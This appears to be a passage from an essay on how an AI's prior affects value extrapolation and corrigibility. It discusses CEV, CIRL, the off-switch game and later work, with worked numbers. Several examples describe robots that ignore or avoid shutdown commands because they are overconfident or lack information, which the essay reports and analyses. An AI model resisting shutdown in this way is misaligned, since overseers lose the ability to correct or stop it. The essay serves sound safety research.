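In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposed a way to leave even the goals to the system. The first superintelligent AI would work out what humanity would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would then act where these wishes agree.

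Yudkowsky's example of knowing more is a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses it is there. The diamond is in box B. Fred would ask for box B if he knew this, so Yudkowsky says that in a sense Fred already wants box B, and that giving him box A would not really help him.

Applying the example to priors supports using the AI's prior, since the AI's belief replaces Fred's and only his wish for a diamond is kept. This is clearly right when the AI has seen inside the boxes, but no comparable observation would settle whether the insects suffer. Suppose the AI's prior assigns a probability of 0.4 to their suffering, the woman's assigns 0.2, and the trouble of sparing them has risen to 1.5 for her. If the AI counts its 0.4 as something she would know if she knew more, sparing them is worth 2.4 and the AI leaves them alone. If it keeps her 0.2, sparing them is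 worth 1.2 and it sprays. On Dai's caring interpretation, her 0.2 is one of the values that the method is supposed to extrapolate, and using the 0.4 would overwrite it.

Yudkowsky's proposal contains a clause that could prevent this. The system should extrapolate people's wishes in the way they would want it to, so the woman might ask it to correct her errors about insect nerves and leave the rest of her prior alone. He also wants the system to work out what code humanity would like a superintelligent AI to run. Any such code includes a prior, explicit or implicit, so the proposal covers priors, but only after a first version of the system has worked out that code using the prior its programmers gave it.

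Dai's case of a person with no settled prior also has a place in the scheme. Yudkowsky uses "spread" for wishes that an extrapolation can't predict and "muddle" for wishes that contradict each other. If the woman could end up anywhere between 0.1 and 0.3, her prior has spread, while Ellsberg's choosers are muddled. Yudkowsky wants a young AI that meets too much of either not to guess, but to leave the problem pending, call a programmer or shut down. That is possible for a question like whether to spray. The AI can't leave its whole prior pending, because it needs some weights on possible worlds to predict what the woman would want. (Matolcsi's provisional weights in *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* meet the same need until his long reflection.)

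### Choosing a prior requires a prior

Yudkowsky writes that "one cannot bootstrap from a vacuum," meaning that a system needs a working definition of what people want before it can look for a better one. The same is true of priors, because an AI needs a prior to judge which candidate priors would lead to good results.

Suppose the starting prior gives insect suffering a weight of 0.4, and the AI must choose a permanent weight from three candidates. It scores each by the natural logarithm of the probability the candidate gives to the truth, so a score closer to zero is better. It doesn't know the truth, so it averages the scores using its current weight of 0.4.

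| Candidate weight | Expected score |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 × ln 0.2 + 0.6 × ln 0.8 = −0.78 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 × ln 0.4 + 0.6 × ln 0.6 = −0.67 |
| 0.7 | 0.4 × ln 0.7 + 0.6 × ln 0.3 = −0.87 |

The AI selects the prior it started with. This would happen whatever the starting number was, because statisticians design such scoring rules so that people expect to do best by reporting what they believe. An AI that sets out to find the most accurate prior, and has no new evidence, will therefore report that it already has it. It may be completely sincere. (Scoring candidates by expected utility gives the AI the same kind of reason to keep its prior, as with the crops in the valley.)

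Designers could also tell the AI to prefer the simplest prior, but then they must choose the language in which it measures simplicity. If they tell it to prefer the prior people would endorse on reflection, it must predict their reflection, and its predictions depend on its starting prior. Dai's condition runs into the same difficulty. An AI that is unsure whether probabilities measure reality or caring could give each view some weight and average the results, but those weights are part of a prior too. Using the figures in the first table, equal weights give 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.75, and the AI sprays. If it gives the caring view a weight of 0.8, the average is 1.02 and it spares the insects.

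Philosophers have known a version of this problem since antiquity. We need some true beliefs to test which methods of forming beliefs are reliable, but we need a reliable method to tell which beliefs are true. Roderick Chisholm's answer was to start with particular things we take ourselves to know and use them to judge the methods. People manage this without first justifying their starting point, and an AI might too. The regress shows that the designers will have influenced the AI's choice of prior, but that choice may still be good.

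### Where different starting points lead to the same place

How much the starting prior matters depends on whether different priors eventually lead to similar beliefs. Bostrom expects many to do so once a superintelligent system has analysed a realistic amount of data. He concludes that designers only have to avoid a prior so extreme that the system can't learn vital truths.

This is plausible for ordinary facts. Suppose one AI gives a proposed law of physics a probability of 0.01 and another gives it 0.9, and each experiment produces a result that is twice as likely if the law is true as if it is false. After ten experiments, their probabilities are 0.91 and 0.9999. After twenty, both are above 0.999, and it no longer matters which prior the designers chose.

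Evidence has the same limits here as it had with the universal prior. It can't make an AI accept a law it has ruled out, or settle a question that an AI won't risk testing or that no observation bears on. The experiments could make the two AIs agree about physics, chemistry and the nervous systems of insects, while one still assigned a probability of 0.01 to insects suffering and the other 0.9.

Reflection might make different priors converge even where evidence can't. Yudkowsky considers the same possibility for definitions of what people want. Different initial versions of his system might all revise themselves into essentially the same final version, or they might end up as different ones, each stable and acceptable by its own standards.

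A toy model shows how either could happen. Let *p* be the weight that the AI currently gives to insect suffering. The AI simulates the woman thinking the question over. *p* affects which arguments the AI shows her, so it also affects her conclusion. The AI then adopts her conclusion as its new *p* and repeats the process.

| How her conclusion depends on *p* | Starting from 0.4 | Starting from 0.6 |
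|---|---|---|
| *p*/2 + 0.1 | 0.30, 0.25, 0.23, … towards 0.2 | 0.40, 0.30, 0.25, … towards 0.2 |
| 3*p*² − 2*p*³ | 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, … towards 0 | 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, … towards 1 |

In the first row, the woman's own views pull every starting point towards 0.2. In the second, each round exaggerates the AI's existing lean, so two AIs that began fairly close together end up certain of opposite things. Each AI would say that she endorsed its prior on reflection.

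Nobody knows which row is more like real human reflection. Designers could at least run the process from many starting points before acting on the result. If the answers differ widely, the system is not discovering an answer to that question, and people will have to decide it. Agreement would be more reassuring, but all the starting points could share a flaw. If every version simulates the woman with the same mistaken model of how people reason, they may all arrive at the same wrong number.

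### A robot with a prior over what people want

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) introduced a well-known design, based on an explicit prior, for an AI that defers to people. A person and a robot play a game in which both receive the same reward. The reward depends on the person's preferences, which only the person knows. The robot starts with a prior over the possible preferences and updates it based on what the person does. Because the robot is designed to maximize the reward but doesn't know what produces it, it has a reason to watch the person, who in turn has a reason to teach it.

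The game leaves out the disagreement that concerned Demski. The person and the robot share one model of how actions change the world, and the robot's starting prior is common knowledge between them. The robot has to learn only the reward. It would take a different game to model a person who expects a plan to fail and a robot that, given the same evidence, expects it to succeed.

The prior over preferences is still a useful test of Dai's condition, because it looks like the most factual part of a prior. People have preferences, and an AI can study them. If designers could leave any part of the choice to the system, they should be able to leave this one.

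In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used the same idea to ask when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Let *U* be the action's value to the person. Acting is worth E[*U*] to the robot, and switching off is worth 0. If the person knows *U* and never makes mistakes, waiting is worth E[max(*U*, 0)], because the person allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting is therefore never worth less than the better of the other two options, and it is worth more whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

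The robot's reason to wait therefore comes from its own uncertainty. Suppose the action is worth either 10 or −10, and the person judges it correctly 95% of the time. If the robot assigns probability *p* to the good case, acting is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10. Waiting is worth 9.5*p* − 0.5(1 − *p*) = 10*p* − 0.5.

| Robot's prior that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for the person | What the robot does |
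|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 6 | 7.5 | Waits |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.4 | Acts |
| 1 | 10 | 9.5 | Acts |

The robot acts without waiting whenever *p* is above 0.95, its estimate of the person's reliability. If the action is in fact bad, the first robot will probably let the person stop it, while the other two will go ahead and the person will lose 10. All three robots have the same goal of serving the person, and the other two differ from the first only in having a worse prior.

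Suppose the person reaches the switch before the robot has done anything, and the robot could ignore the command. An attempt to switch it off is 19 times as likely if the action is bad as if it is good (0.95 against 0.05). The first robot's probability that the action is good falls from 0.8 to 0.17, so it obeys. The second robot's falls only from 0.99 to 0.84, so it attributes the command to human error. If the person tried again, and the second attempt was independent of any mistake in the first, the second robot's probability would fall to 0.22 and it would obey too. The third robot would never obey, because it has ruled out the possibility that the action is bad and so has to explain every command as a mistake.

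In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018), Ryan Carey constructed examples of this kind of failure in the cooperative game (CIRL). In them, the programmers' error in specifying the possible reward functions removes the robot's incentive to follow a shutdown command. The robot has a reason to obey only if it learns something from the command about which actions are valuable, and a robot with the wrong set of possible reward functions may learn nothing, or the wrong thing. Carey concluded that it should be possible to switch a system off under much weaker assumptions, for example that one small, verified part of it works correctly, rather than that a whole prior or reward function is correct.

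Complete obedience avoids this problem but can serve the person less well. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) that when a person is not perfectly rational, a robot that infers the person's preferences can always do better than one that follows orders literally. This advantage depends on the robot having a good model of the person. They found that the robot does worse when its model is wrong about which features of the world the person cares about, or about how rational the person is. They looked at ways for a robot to detect such errors, and suggested that robots should use their own judgement about orders but err on the side of obedience.

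An AI can have a good reason not to wait for a person's approval even if its prior is right. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber and colleagues, 2025) drops the assumption that the person knows everything the AI knows, and finds that an AI helping a perfectly rational person will sometimes do best by avoiding shutdown. Suppose an action's value is the sum of two parts. Only the AI sees the first, which is equally likely to be 5, 0 or −5, and only the person sees the second, which is equally likely to be 3 or −3. Neither can tell the other what they see. Their best plan is for the AI to act without asking when it sees 5, ask when it sees 0, and switch off when it sees −5. If it also asked when it saw 5, the person couldn't tell a 5 from a 0, and on seeing −3 would stop some actions worth 5 − 3 = 2. Asking in both cases would lower their average from 2.17 to 1.83.

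To the person at the switch, this AI looks just like the robot with the prior of 0.99, because both go ahead without asking and expect the person to be glad. A record of ordinary successes would do little to help the person tell them apart, because a prior that fails in the way Bostrom had in mind does so only on rare and important questions.

Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) makes deference independent of the system's prior over preferences. Nayebi gives the system separate utility functions for obeying people, keeping the off switch available, telling the truth, limiting its side effects and doing its task. Their weights are far enough apart that no gain on the task can justify disobedience. The third robot would then obey even though it was certain that its action was good. This is closer to what Carey asked for, since a mistake about what people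 want no longer removes the reason to stop. But the system still has to predict which of its actions would make the switch unavailable, using whatever prior it has.
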